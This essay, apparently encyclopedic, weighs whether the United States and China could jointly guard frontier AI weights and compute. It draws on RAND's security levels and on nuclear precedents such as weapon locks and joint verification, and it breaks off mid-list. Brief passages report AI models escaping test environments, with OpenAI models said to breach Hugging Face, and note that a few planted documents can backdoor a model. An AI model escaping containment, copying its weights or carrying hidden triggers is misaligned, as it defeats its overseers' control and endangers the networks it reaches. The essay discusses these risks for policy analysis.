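# Joint security for AI models and computing power between rival states

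## What would be protected, and from whom

Joint safeguarding is an arrangement in which rival states share methods, standards, equipment or inspections to protect a sensitive technology. The United States and the Soviet Union tried versions of it with nuclear weapons. Researchers now ask whether the United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, could do something similar for their most advanced AI models and the computers that run them. Each country has reason to fear that these will be stolen or sabotaged, possibly by the other. Protecting them together might build enough trust for the two countries to agree to limit the technology, but they might also accept the protection without the limits, or the arrangement might make theft easier.

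### Weights and compute

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by feeding it enormous quantities of text and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the outputs become good. Anyone who copies the finished file can run the model if they have enough computers of the right kind. "Compute" refers both to these computers, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models, and to the amount of calculation they do.

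The file is worth stealing because it is expensive to make and cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a model of that class cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief skips the data gathering, the research and the training run. He needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan for how the weights fit together, and enough compute to run it, and he may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes the weights as the end product of a developer's whole investment and warns that their theft could wipe out years of technological lead.

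Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that malicious actors could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain its developer. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, just as a developer cannot recall weights it has published.

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which helps the defender because that much data is hard to move unnoticed. The ideas behind a model are much easier to steal. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that this know-how is in source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of it away. Even perfect security for the weights would therefore leave a rival with other routes, including distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs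 of someone else's.

Compute needs guarding partly because a running model's weights sit inside the chips that run it. Compute also limits how many copies of a model can run, so a small gang with a stolen file could run only a few, far fewer than a state with large data centres could. A state that loses its data centres also loses the use of its models, even if every copy of the weights is safe.

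### How secure a model can be

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes by capability and defined a security level (SL) for each class, at which a system can probably keep those attackers out.

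| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; access controls on sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on staff devices; a log of every sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
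| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights, outside production use, on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The cap on outgoing data at SL4 shows how the size of the file can work for the defender. If data can leave a system at only one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file takes more than eleven days to get out, and a guard has that long to notice. (The experts argued hotly over this measure. Some thought it extremely useful, others thought it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.)

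RAND words its definition of SL5 more weakly than those of the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to hold. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach this level and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first version of the requirements. The experts broadly agreed on the lower levels but not on the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the target a priority.

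Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to stopping criminal syndicates and insiders (roughly SL3), while others have made no public commitment. They add that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light by mid-November 2026. The most prominent official American accusation of 2026 concerns distillation rather than the theft of weights. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Chinese developers had distilled American models on a large scale. RAND does count one case, arguably two, in which the weights of a then-leading model leaked permanently, and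 cites press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

The lack of any public report of a stolen frontier model is only weak evidence that none has been stolen, because the public record would look roughly the same if a competent intelligence service had taken one. The most capable intruders usually go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

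### Four threats

Whether two rivals can usefully guard their models together depends on whom they are guarding them against. Criminals and terrorists are the easy case, because a gang could use a capable model to attack hospitals or banks in either country, and neither government would gain from that. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported in November 2026 that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike had found hackers using a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries. The hackers did not need to steal the model, because DeepSeek publishes its weights, but the case gives an idea of what criminals do with a model they can run themselves.

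China's position has been changing. Its leading developers used to give their weights away, which left them with little to guard. According to Ding and Anderson, Alibaba has now released the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without the weights, and in October the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. A state that withholds its models has a reason to protect them from theft. How the two governments would help each other is less obvious, since the SL3 measures that stop criminals are already public. Warnings about particular groups would probably be more useful than advice on methods.

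The rival itself may also be the thief. In April 2026, Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, described China's motives for theft to a US congressional commission. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) explains that the best models now offer a practical advantage in finding and exploiting software flaws. One of them, Anthropic's Mythos, was not on general release, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Stolen weights, algorithms or chips would also help Chinese industry and weaken American companies in world markets.

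Lohn thinks Chinese developers are competing mainly to make cheap models that spread widely. He notes that Beijing blocks American AI services and, according to the US commerce secretary that April, had not bought the American chips that Washington had cleared for sale. He still concludes that China is taking active steps to acquire the technology. His testimony is an American's account of Chinese conduct, and China can point to American conduct too. According to press reports cited by RAND, American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011.

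The two sides still share only a weak interest in leaving each other's models alone. Each would like the other to stop, but neither can easily check that the other has. Lohn estimates that Chinese models are about half a year behind the leading American ones, so the United States has more to lose from theft and China has more to gain. If that gap closes, Beijing might find a mutual promise more attractive.

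The two sides' interests partly overlap on sabotage, which here means damaging the other side's models or compute, or hiding something in them to set off later. Lohn suggests that Chinese leaders fear depending on foreign technology that a supplier could cut off in a crisis, and fear models that their developers could secretly trigger. The second fear has some technical basis, since research he cites shows that as few as 250 documents planted in the training data can put such a trigger into a model. Americans likewise worry about Chinese sabotage, and Lohn mentions Volt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American critical infrastructure.

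Both states would like proof that the equipment and models they depend on have not been tampered with. When a data centre fails, both would also like to know quickly whether the cause was an accident or a third party, before anyone blames the rival. But either state may also want to keep the option of sabotaging the other, which an arrangement that ruled out sabotage would remove.

The last threat comes from the model itself. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. No such case is publicly known, but models from both sides have escaped on a smaller scale. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of the company's enclosed test environment and breached the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually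 take weeks*. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, broke out of a test environment belonging to the British government's AI Security Institute, though Ding and Anderson report that it did not try to breach other companies' websites.

Here the rivals' interests nearly coincide, because a model that spreads across networks will not stop at a border. The defences also overlap with those against espionage, since a cap on outgoing data hinders both a spy and a model that tries to copy its own weights elsewhere. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest that a state could share techniques that reliably reduce the risk of a system replicating itself, provided they reveal nothing commercially or militarily sensitive. That condition is hard to meet, because a developer that explains how its model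 got out also tells the rival's hackers about the security flaw it used.

### The likeliest partner is the likeliest thief

In practice, the same defences have to keep out criminals and foreign intelligence services and keep the model from escaping. Rival states therefore can't share the design of their defences against criminals and runaway models without also revealing how they defend against each other.

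The problem is worst at SL5, the top of RAND's scale, which is meant to stop a handful of the world's most capable states. For either the United States or China, the other is the obvious member of that group. It is also the only partner whose cooperation would make much difference, since it builds the other leading models. Secrecy is also part of the defence, because from SL4 upwards RAND has developers treat details of how they protect the weights as sensitive in their own right.

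Inspections have the same problem. An inspector with enough access to confirm how much compute a data centre holds, and so prove compliance, may also see what security systems it uses and where it is vulnerable, which could help a rival steal from it or attack it. This is called the transparency–security trade-off. Bucknall and colleagues list exposing secrets among four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work might also speed up dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, or give the rival a chance to do direct harm, for example by slipping a hidden flaw into equipment that both sides build together.

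Rivals have still cooperated on strategic technology. Bucknall and colleagues find several reasons: no state can manage some risks alone, the state that is ahead may be safer if its rival also has a particular device, contact can reduce the chance of a war caused by misunderstanding, and some projects cost too much for one country. The first three could apply to protecting AI. The fourth matters little to two governments that each prefer to build their own AI.

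### Kinds of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" to mean that parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals separately and in parallel. Their example is a statement that ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed in Seoul, declaring a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses. "Collaboration" means pursuing a shared goal jointly, as when the American and British AI safety institutes tested a model together. "Cooperation" covers both. The distinction matters in practice for rivals because two states can coordinate without giving each other's engineers access to their facilities.

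Arrangements also differ in what they do. Joint safeguarding protects the technology. Two governments might, for instance, agree on a common test for tamper-proof server cabinets and then each build their own. A confidence-building measure reduces misunderstanding without limiting what anyone can do. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, states let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, and the observed state can inspect the aircraft before take-off. An incident channel, a direct line on which one government warns another of a serious AI accident or attack, would also be a confidence-building measure. Formal limits are binding rules that cap or forbid an activity, such as a treaty against training any model above a set amount of compute.

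Only formal limits restrain anyone directly. Guarding a model does not make it less powerful, and a government that no longer fears theft may feel freer to build something stronger. But security measures can also provide the tools that formal limits would need. *AI Security Priorities* argues that if hardware controlled who could use a model's weights, states could make commitments about deployment that others could verify. Both effects are plausible, and it is not possible to tell by reasoning alone which is stronger.

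There is no direct evidence from AI, because by mid-November 2026 the United States and China had announced no working arrangement to protect weights or compute jointly, and none had otherwise become known. Bucknall and colleagues found that researchers from the two countries collaborate more than those from any other pair of countries, while the two governments cooperated far less on AI. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, US officials complained about distillation. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* quotes an American official as saying that the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

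What evidence there is comes from neighbouring cases, such as nuclear weapons, promises about hacking and conditions on exported chips, and from the detail of proposals that nobody has yet tried. Five questions make them comparable:

- What did the parties share? A general idea, a working device and a seat in the control room carry very different risks.
- How did they keep their secrets? Any arrangement for AI would have to solve this before anything else.
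- What did each side gain? A state that gains nothing has little reason to stay.
- Did restraint follow? The parties may have gone on to limit their weapons or their conduct, or they may only have guarded them better.
- Why did the arrangement last, or why did it end? A scheme that works only while relations are good offers little protection in the years when the rivals fear each other most.

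## Nuclear weapon locks: American help for the Soviet Union, refused to China and Pakistan

In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about the permissive action link (PAL), a lock it was fitting to its own nuclear weapons. A PAL stops anyone from detonating a weapon without first entering a code. A state might want its enemy to have such a device, since a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a war that neither government wanted. Thirty years later the United States refused similar help to China, and after that to Pakistan.

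### How the lock works

American officials first wanted the lock because the United States kept nuclear weapons at European bases where allied crews flew the aircraft. Around 1960, an inspection team found one of these planes on a runway, armed and ready to take off, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The inspectors asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb.

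The earliest PALs were three-digit combination locks. Some blocked the space where the crew had to insert a part, and others broke an electrical circuit. In a 1961 memo, Agnew described a better design, in which a small decoder sits in a part of the weapon that is hard to reach and a cable connects it to a socket the crew can reach easily. Until the decoder receives the right code, it interrupts the arming circuit, so the capacitors that fire the detonators cannot charge. To bypass the decoder, a thief would have to take the weapon apart and reassemble it.

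All of this can be explained briefly while revealing very little about the bomb. But designers realised that a competent intruder could wire around a lock attached to the outer circuitry, so in later versions they buried the lock deep inside the weapon. They also wrapped the lock, or the whole weapon, in a skin that ruins the weapon if anyone cuts through it. One weapons designer compared bypassing a PAL to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". The lock also disables the weapon after too many wrong guesses. In some cases, according to *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms*, a New York Times report by Sanger and Broad (2007), it then sets off a small explosion in the warhead to make it useless.

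An engineer needs to know the warhead in detail to build a lock like that. The engineer must work out where the lock can go, and which part to destroy so that the weapon never works again, without causing a nuclear explosion. A lock made for an American warhead would not fit a Chinese one without changes. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the design would teach a foreign engineer about American warheads, because the details are secret.

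### What Moscow learned

The United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links (PALs). Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, dates the sharing to 1961–63 and classifies what was shared as basic technology in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Officials told Sanger and Broad that the United States had in the past shared ideas about such safeguards, but not the technologies. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) refers more loosely to sharing technology with the Soviet Union, but there is no sign that the United States ever sent it a lock.

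The Americans had little more than an idea to share at that point. The Executive Office of the President's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) outlines a crash programme that Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, drew up that June to fit locks to the weapons in Europe. The programme received the highest national priority only in March 1963, under the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August officials were still waiting for a feasibility study before deciding whether to lock the Minuteman missiles based in the United States.

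The United States told the Soviets about the locks partly by describing them in public. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, spoke about them at an arms-control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. An academic journal printed the speech the following year.

What the Soviets did with the information is much less clear. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, wrote that they relied on "people watching people who watched still other people" instead of locks, but the Soviet general Anatoli Gribkov had implied in a 1994 book that they had some kind of technical control at some point. Accounts also disagree about when the contacts began. Some date the first American approach to 1971 and say that the Soviets were not interested, though they may be referring to a direct offer of design details rather than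 a speech. The evidence that Americans shared information in the early 1960s is reasonably strong, but nobody has shown that this led to changes in any Soviet weapons.

A general description protected American secrets well because it left out everything about the warhead. It also cost little and needed no inspections or continuing goodwill, but it gave the United States no way to find out whether the Soviets had acted on it. The lock put no limit on either side's arsenal. The Cuban missile crisis is much more likely to have led the two governments to agree on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban in 1963 than anything Americans had told the Soviets about locks.

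### The refusal to China

By the early 1990s it was too late to keep China from getting nuclear weapons, which it had had since the 1960s, but the Clinton administration still decided that sharing PALs would be too risky. According to Sanger and Broad, whose account of the decision relies largely on unnamed officials, experts inside the administration feared that the technology would improve Chinese warheads and show China how American systems worked.

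Ding gives this episode a longer span, from 1990 to 1999. Coll's Washington Post article *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* (2001) reports that Danny Stillman, a weapons scientist and intelligence analyst from Los Alamos, made nine trips to China in those years. He visited nearly all of its secret nuclear weapons facilities and, with official permission, talked at length to its scientists and generals. He made six of the trips after retiring in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Blocks Book*.

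So American and Chinese weapons experts had some contact. Stillman came home with photographs, histories of the Chinese programme and, by his own count, the names of more than 2,000 scientists. His visits taught the Americans a great deal about China, but they were far from joint engineering work.

Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, thought the secrecy was nonsense. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he told Sanger and Broad, naming India, Pakistan, China and Iran. Siegfried Hecker, another former director of the laboratory, disputes the common American belief that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through imitation and theft, and argues that this belief underestimates how well China can innovate alone (Hecker, 2026). If he is right, keeping the lock from China probably did less to hold back its warheads than officials supposed.

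### The refusal to Pakistan

American officials debated whether to share the locks with Pakistan at least twice, first in 1998, just after Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons, and again after the attacks of September 2001. Both times, atomic scientists wanted to share them, but officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that doing so would be illegal under American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, which include China but not Pakistan. In 1998 the Clinton administration also still hoped to persuade Pakistan to give up its weapons, and helping to guard them would have been at odds with that aim. By 2001 that hope was gone, but some officials now worried, as their predecessors had with China, that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the lock.

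Pakistani officials had their own objection, as they suspected that an American device inside their warheads might hide a "kill switch" that would let the United States disable the weapons. Because a lock is designed to stop a weapon from working, the recipient has to trust the giver about who can use it to do that.

American policymakers also objected that locks could raise the overall risk. According to RAND, they feared that Pakistan, with firmer control over launches, would keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness. A government without locks can guard against a rogue launch by keeping warheads apart from their missiles, so that no single unit has a working weapon. Once it has locks, it may feel able to assemble the weapons and send them to units in the field. If locks halve the danger from each ready weapon but the government keeps twice as many ready, the total danger stays the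 same, even before counting the added risk of theft in transit or a hasty launch in a crisis.

The Americans had some reason to take this objection seriously. Their own armed forces resisted PALs for a long time, and accepted them partly because locked weapons could be dispersed more freely in times of tension. Still, nobody knows how Pakistan would have behaved. The objection is also rather broad, since it applies to any measure that makes a dangerous weapon easier to control. Whether to help depends on how much the recipient would change its habits, which an outsider can only guess.

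Instead of PALs, the United States gave Pakistan almost $100 million in help over six years, including training, fences, surveillance systems, helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, a 2010 report by the arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis, gives a similar total and says that American law and Pakistani sensitivities limited what the two countries could do.

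Pakistan often would not show the Americans where or how it used the programme's equipment, because that could reveal where its weapons were or how much bomb fuel it was making. Many in its army believed the Americans really wanted to find the arsenal and, if necessary, disable it. A former official who had worked on the programme told Sanger and Broad that "you are never sure what you really accomplished". American intelligence still judged in 2007 that the weapons were safe under the conditions of the time.

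### Does complexity explain the difference?

The United States helped its most dangerous enemy with locks but turned down two weaker states, which is odd if locks make everyone safer. Ding thinks the technology largely explains the difference. A state can describe a simple device in general terms, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts pick up by doing the work and can't fully write down. To pass that on, scientists have to discuss in detail how the device behaves in a real weapon, while judging what they can say without giving away a secret. Ding argues that they can do this only if they have built up trust by working together. Without such contact, a government that wants to help may be unable to do so safely.

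He supports the theory with interviews and archival documents from four cases. The cases cover safety devices as well as locks. For example, an environmental sensing device can distinguish a missile's normal flight from a fall off a loading truck, which helps prevent an accidental explosion.

| Recipient | Technology | Contact between experts, on Ding's theory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Basic | Little needed | Shared |
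| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Too little | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Too little | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Shared |

Earlier writers put more weight on the motives of the country giving help. Helping another country keep its nuclear weapons safe can cause the giver political trouble at home and abroad. It can also add to the spread of nuclear weapons, either by signalling approval that tempts other countries to build them or by encouraging the recipient to take more risks.

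Political risk does not explain the Soviet case well. Advising the main enemy on guarding its nuclear weapons within weeks of the Cuban crisis was surely at least as awkward as anything Clinton would have had to defend over China. Proliferation risk is a better explanation, because the Soviet Union already had a large arsenal and a general idea about locks would not have improved its warheads. But that was true only because the lock was simple. When officials feared that PALs would show China how American systems worked, they were worried about proliferation because the device was complex. Ding's theory therefore overlaps with this explanation, since it partly explains where the proliferation risk comes from.

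The law alone does not explain why the United States refused to give Pakistan locks. The 2001 legal analysis found that even protective gear would be illegal help for a nuclear weapons programme, but the United States went on to supply a great deal of it. It had also found a way round the law to help France. From the early 1970s, American scientists listened to French colleagues describe their warhead designs and told them whether they were on the right track, a practice called "negative guidance" or "20 questions". In both cases officials stretched the rules when they wanted to. With Pakistan they stopped short of supplying the device that goes inside the warhead, roughly where Ding would expect.

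Ding's theory relies most on the contrast between Russia and China. Both cases involved complex devices, but only Russia got the help, after its weapons scientists had begun working with American ones. But the motives also differed. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Americans feared for the security of Russian weapons as they never had for that of Chinese ones. According to federal scientists who spoke to Sanger and Broad, the American and Russian governments declassified warhead information to speed up the exchange. Governments that want cooperation badly enough can create the contact between scientists that it needs, so contact may be partly a result of motive.

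The United States may have refused Pakistan even a plain description of a simple lock. In *No PALs For Paks*, Lewis (2007) recalls that a friend wrote an article in 1999 arguing that the coup in Pakistan showed the need to declassify basic information about PALs. If Washington was still withholding the basics, the obstacle must have been law or politics rather than complexity.

With only four cases, the safest reading is that sharing a complex device requires both a willing giver and experts who already know each other, while sharing a simple one requires only a willing giver. RAND concludes more broadly that earlier contact was important to success with the Soviet Union and that its absence hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. That conclusion fits Russia in the 1990s much better than the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, when a speech could convey most of the information.

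### The AI comparison

RAND compares PALs directly with methods for making AI safer, and most of its technical examples look more like the later locks. The closest example is interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model. It is mainly meant to provide evidence that a system is safe to use, but in a few cases it has also led to more efficient designs. A state that shared this work would teach its rival how the technology works, as American officials feared they would if they gave China PALs.

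Two other examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, carry a different risk. In the first, people rate a model's outputs and developers train it to produce more of what the raters like, which works equally well for instilling values that Americans would dislike. A cyberattack test could help a developer train a model to attack better. Even simple methods like these can be dangerous in a rival's hands, so Ding's distinction does not settle whether sharing them is wise. The readiness objection also applies, since an army is more likely to use an AI system that is more controllable.

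The closest thing to the simple lock in RAND's comparison is a set of practices that a government can describe without revealing a model's internals: how to manage risks, which dangerous abilities should count as red lines, and how to report incidents. RAND considers these the safer subjects for talks with China. They are procedures, however, and RAND gives no example of an AI safety device that would be as useful to a rival and as harmless to explain as the lock the Americans described in 1962.

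RAND considers the argument that secrecy is futile because China's researchers will discover most of the same things themselves, much as Hecker argues about China's weapons scientists. RAND accepts that this is partly true, but replies that a technical lead of even a few months could matter a great deal if AI progress speeds up.

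## Nuclear laboratories working together: the United States with Russia and with China

Ding considers contact between American and Russian weapons scientists decisive, and some of that contact began in 1988, when each side measured one of the other's nuclear explosions. American weapons scientists also visited their Chinese counterparts for years and started joint projects with them in the 1990s, but the projects collapsed amid accusations of spying.

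### Two explosions in 1988

The Joint Verification Experiment consisted of two underground nuclear tests, one in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to try out ways of checking compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they had signed in 1974. The treaty forbids underground tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they had kept to the limit since 1976, but the US Senate had never approved the treaty, and the US government accused the Soviet Union of cheating.

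The accusation came from seismology. An underground explosion sends out waves like those of an earthquake, and stations around the world record their strength as a magnitude. Analysts then work back to the yield with the formula

M = a + b log q + c

where M is the magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, a and b are constants taken from past explosions of known yield, and c is a correction for the local geology. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens the waves, while the rock under Kazakhstan lets them through, so the same bomb looks bigger in Kazakhstan. After an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, the formula based on Nevada gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

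According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, US Air Force reviewers accepted in 1977 that readings of Soviet tests needed a correction for geology. They recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be sure of never underestimating the size of a Soviet test. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the charges of cheating on a failure to allow properly for geology.

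Officials also told Congress that seismic estimates were accurate only to within a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But the chance that a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less was under one in 40, and it was just as likely to measure more than 600, so a country that cheated could not count on the error being in its favour. Analysts could reduce the error by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If each of n independent methods is accurate to within a factor K, together they are accurate to within K^(1/√n), so three methods each accurate to within a factor of two give a combined factor of about 1.5.

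President Reagan preferred an American method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The cable records only the movement of the rock, so the visitors never need to see the warhead. But they need two details that a weapons designer would rather not discuss. One is the bomb's exact position, because an error of one metre can change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The other is what is packed around the bomb in its canister, which also affects the reading.

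Several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada for the first test. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX measured the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have meant the United States had violated the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations measured 140 kilotons. Washington had called this kind of seismic evidence unreliable. American officials said the test was under the limit. If they were right, CORRTEX was still within its stated margin of error, but it was no better than the seismic method it was supposed to replace.

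The United States would not publish the yield of the Kazakh test, although a Soviet deputy foreign minister reportedly said that Moscow was willing to, so outside scientists could not compare the methods properly. Van der Vink and Paine had a stake in the argument because they worked for organisations that had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union. However, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic stations.

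### How far the experiment led to limits

Negotiators wrote detailed new rules for verification, and on 25 September 1990 the Senate unanimously consented to the treaty. The experiment had shown that each side would let the other's scientists bring equipment to within metres of a live bomb, which would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier. *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011) claims that technical cooperation played a critical role in every major arms-control agreement, and cites the experiment as one of several examples. Pregenzer worked at Sandia, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, and recommended more cooperation of this kind.

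Both sides had already said for 12 years that they were observing the limit, so the experiment did not produce it. The limit was also not very demanding. In 1974 the American side had raised its proposal from 100 to 150 kilotons because the defence secretary insisted, and both countries were free to test much larger warheads before the treaty took effect. They carried out about 500 tests under the treaty between the date it took effect and its ratification.

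Van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that CORRTEX helped delay a complete test ban. CORRTEX requires a hole dug beside the bomb in advance, so it can't detect a secret test. White House officials told Scientific American privately that they hoped progress on the old treaty would draw attention away from a full ban. A full ban required seismic stations inside the other country, and scientists outside the two governments' weapons programmes were already setting these up. In 1986, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences had agreed to install three around the Kazakh test site. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success* describes a trial in the spring of 1988 in which Soviet and American scientists in California detected a small conventional explosion in Nevada, 130 miles away.

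Testing stopped largely for other reasons. In February 1989 two Soviet tests leaked radioactive material, and a protest movement in Kazakhstan forced the government to wind down the test site there. The last Soviet test was in October 1990. Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests in 1992, and both countries signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. So the experiment probably made it easier to verify and ratify a limit that both governments had already accepted, but there is much less reason to think it made either government want a stricter one.

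### Guarding nuclear material in Russia

The Soviet Union had protected its nuclear weapons and bomb fuel mainly with closed borders, secret police and well-paid staff, all of which were disappearing when the country broke up in 1991. In 1992 a worker at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time, and the police caught him only by chance. The US Congress had just begun to fund a programme later known as Cooperative Threat Reduction, or Nunn–Lugar after the two senators who proposed it. American weapons laboratories also began to work directly with their Russian counterparts.

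They started with quick repairs, such as bricking up windows, hardening doors, changing locks and putting seals on containers. Later they installed cameras, motion sensors, alarm stations, radiation detectors at exits and computer systems to record how much material each building held. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2007 that the Department of Energy had spent about $1.3 billion on securing nuclear material in Russia and some other countries and counted 175 buildings as secured. That count included buildings that had received only the quick repairs. American agencies had spent about $920 million more on Russian warhead sites and had finished work at 62 of the 97 they planned to secure.

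The Americans wanted to see what they had paid for, and the Russians wanted to limit what else they saw. Russia let them into many places that had been closed to foreigners for decades, but not into the plants where it assembles warheads. At some sensitive buildings, the Americans had to accept photographs or written assurances instead of visits. The United States paid for a fortified plutonium store at Mayak in the Urals, but the two governments never agreed on how Americans could measure what Russia put inside. Neither side had to explain how its warheads worked for any of this, because fences and cameras are not secret.

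*Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) calls the work in Russia instrumental in reducing the dangers from scattered weapons, poorly guarded material and underemployed scientists. Critics in Congress objected that American money freed Russian money for new weapons, and auditors doubted whether Russia would maintain the equipment. The Podolsk case makes it very plausible that doors, scales and radiation detectors prevented some thefts, though nobody can count how many.

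Before much of this work began, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in July 1991 to cut their long-range weapons. Nunn–Lugar money then paid to destroy missiles and submarines that Russia had to give up. The help made the cuts quicker and safer, but it did not persuade Moscow to agree to them.

The weapons laboratories also prepared for arms cuts that never happened. Pregenzer describes a project in which a Russian institute built a system for tracking warheads in storage and in transit, and Sandia's experts helped to evaluate it. The system used only Russian technology, so Russia did not have to trust American electronics near its warheads. The project ended in December 2008, just short of a full test. The agreement that had covered such exchanges since 1994 had expired in 2005.

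Most of the rest ended within a few years. In 2013 Russia let the main Nunn–Lugar agreement lapse, and its defence ministry dropped out. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the United States cut back contacts between the laboratories. That December, Russian officials told the Americans that Russia would end nearly all the remaining joint security work on its territory.

### An answer without the data

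Guarding plutonium does not prove that it has left a weapons programme. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, began the Trilateral Initiative to develop a way to prove this. The two states would put surplus plutonium under IAEA inspection, including plutonium still in the form of warhead parts. But the shape, mass and exact composition of those parts are secret, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the two states to help others build a bomb. This limited what they could show the agency's inspectors, who come from many countries.

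The solution was an information barrier, equipment that measures something secret and shows inspectors only an agreed result. For plutonium it works as follows:

1. The host country's staff place a closed container inside a shielded measuring chamber. The inspectors see the container but never its contents.
2. A detector records the gamma rays that come through the wall of the container. Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 emit them at slightly different energies, so the detector can work out the proportions of the two. Weapons-grade plutonium contains little plutonium-240, and the agreed test was a ratio of less than one to ten.
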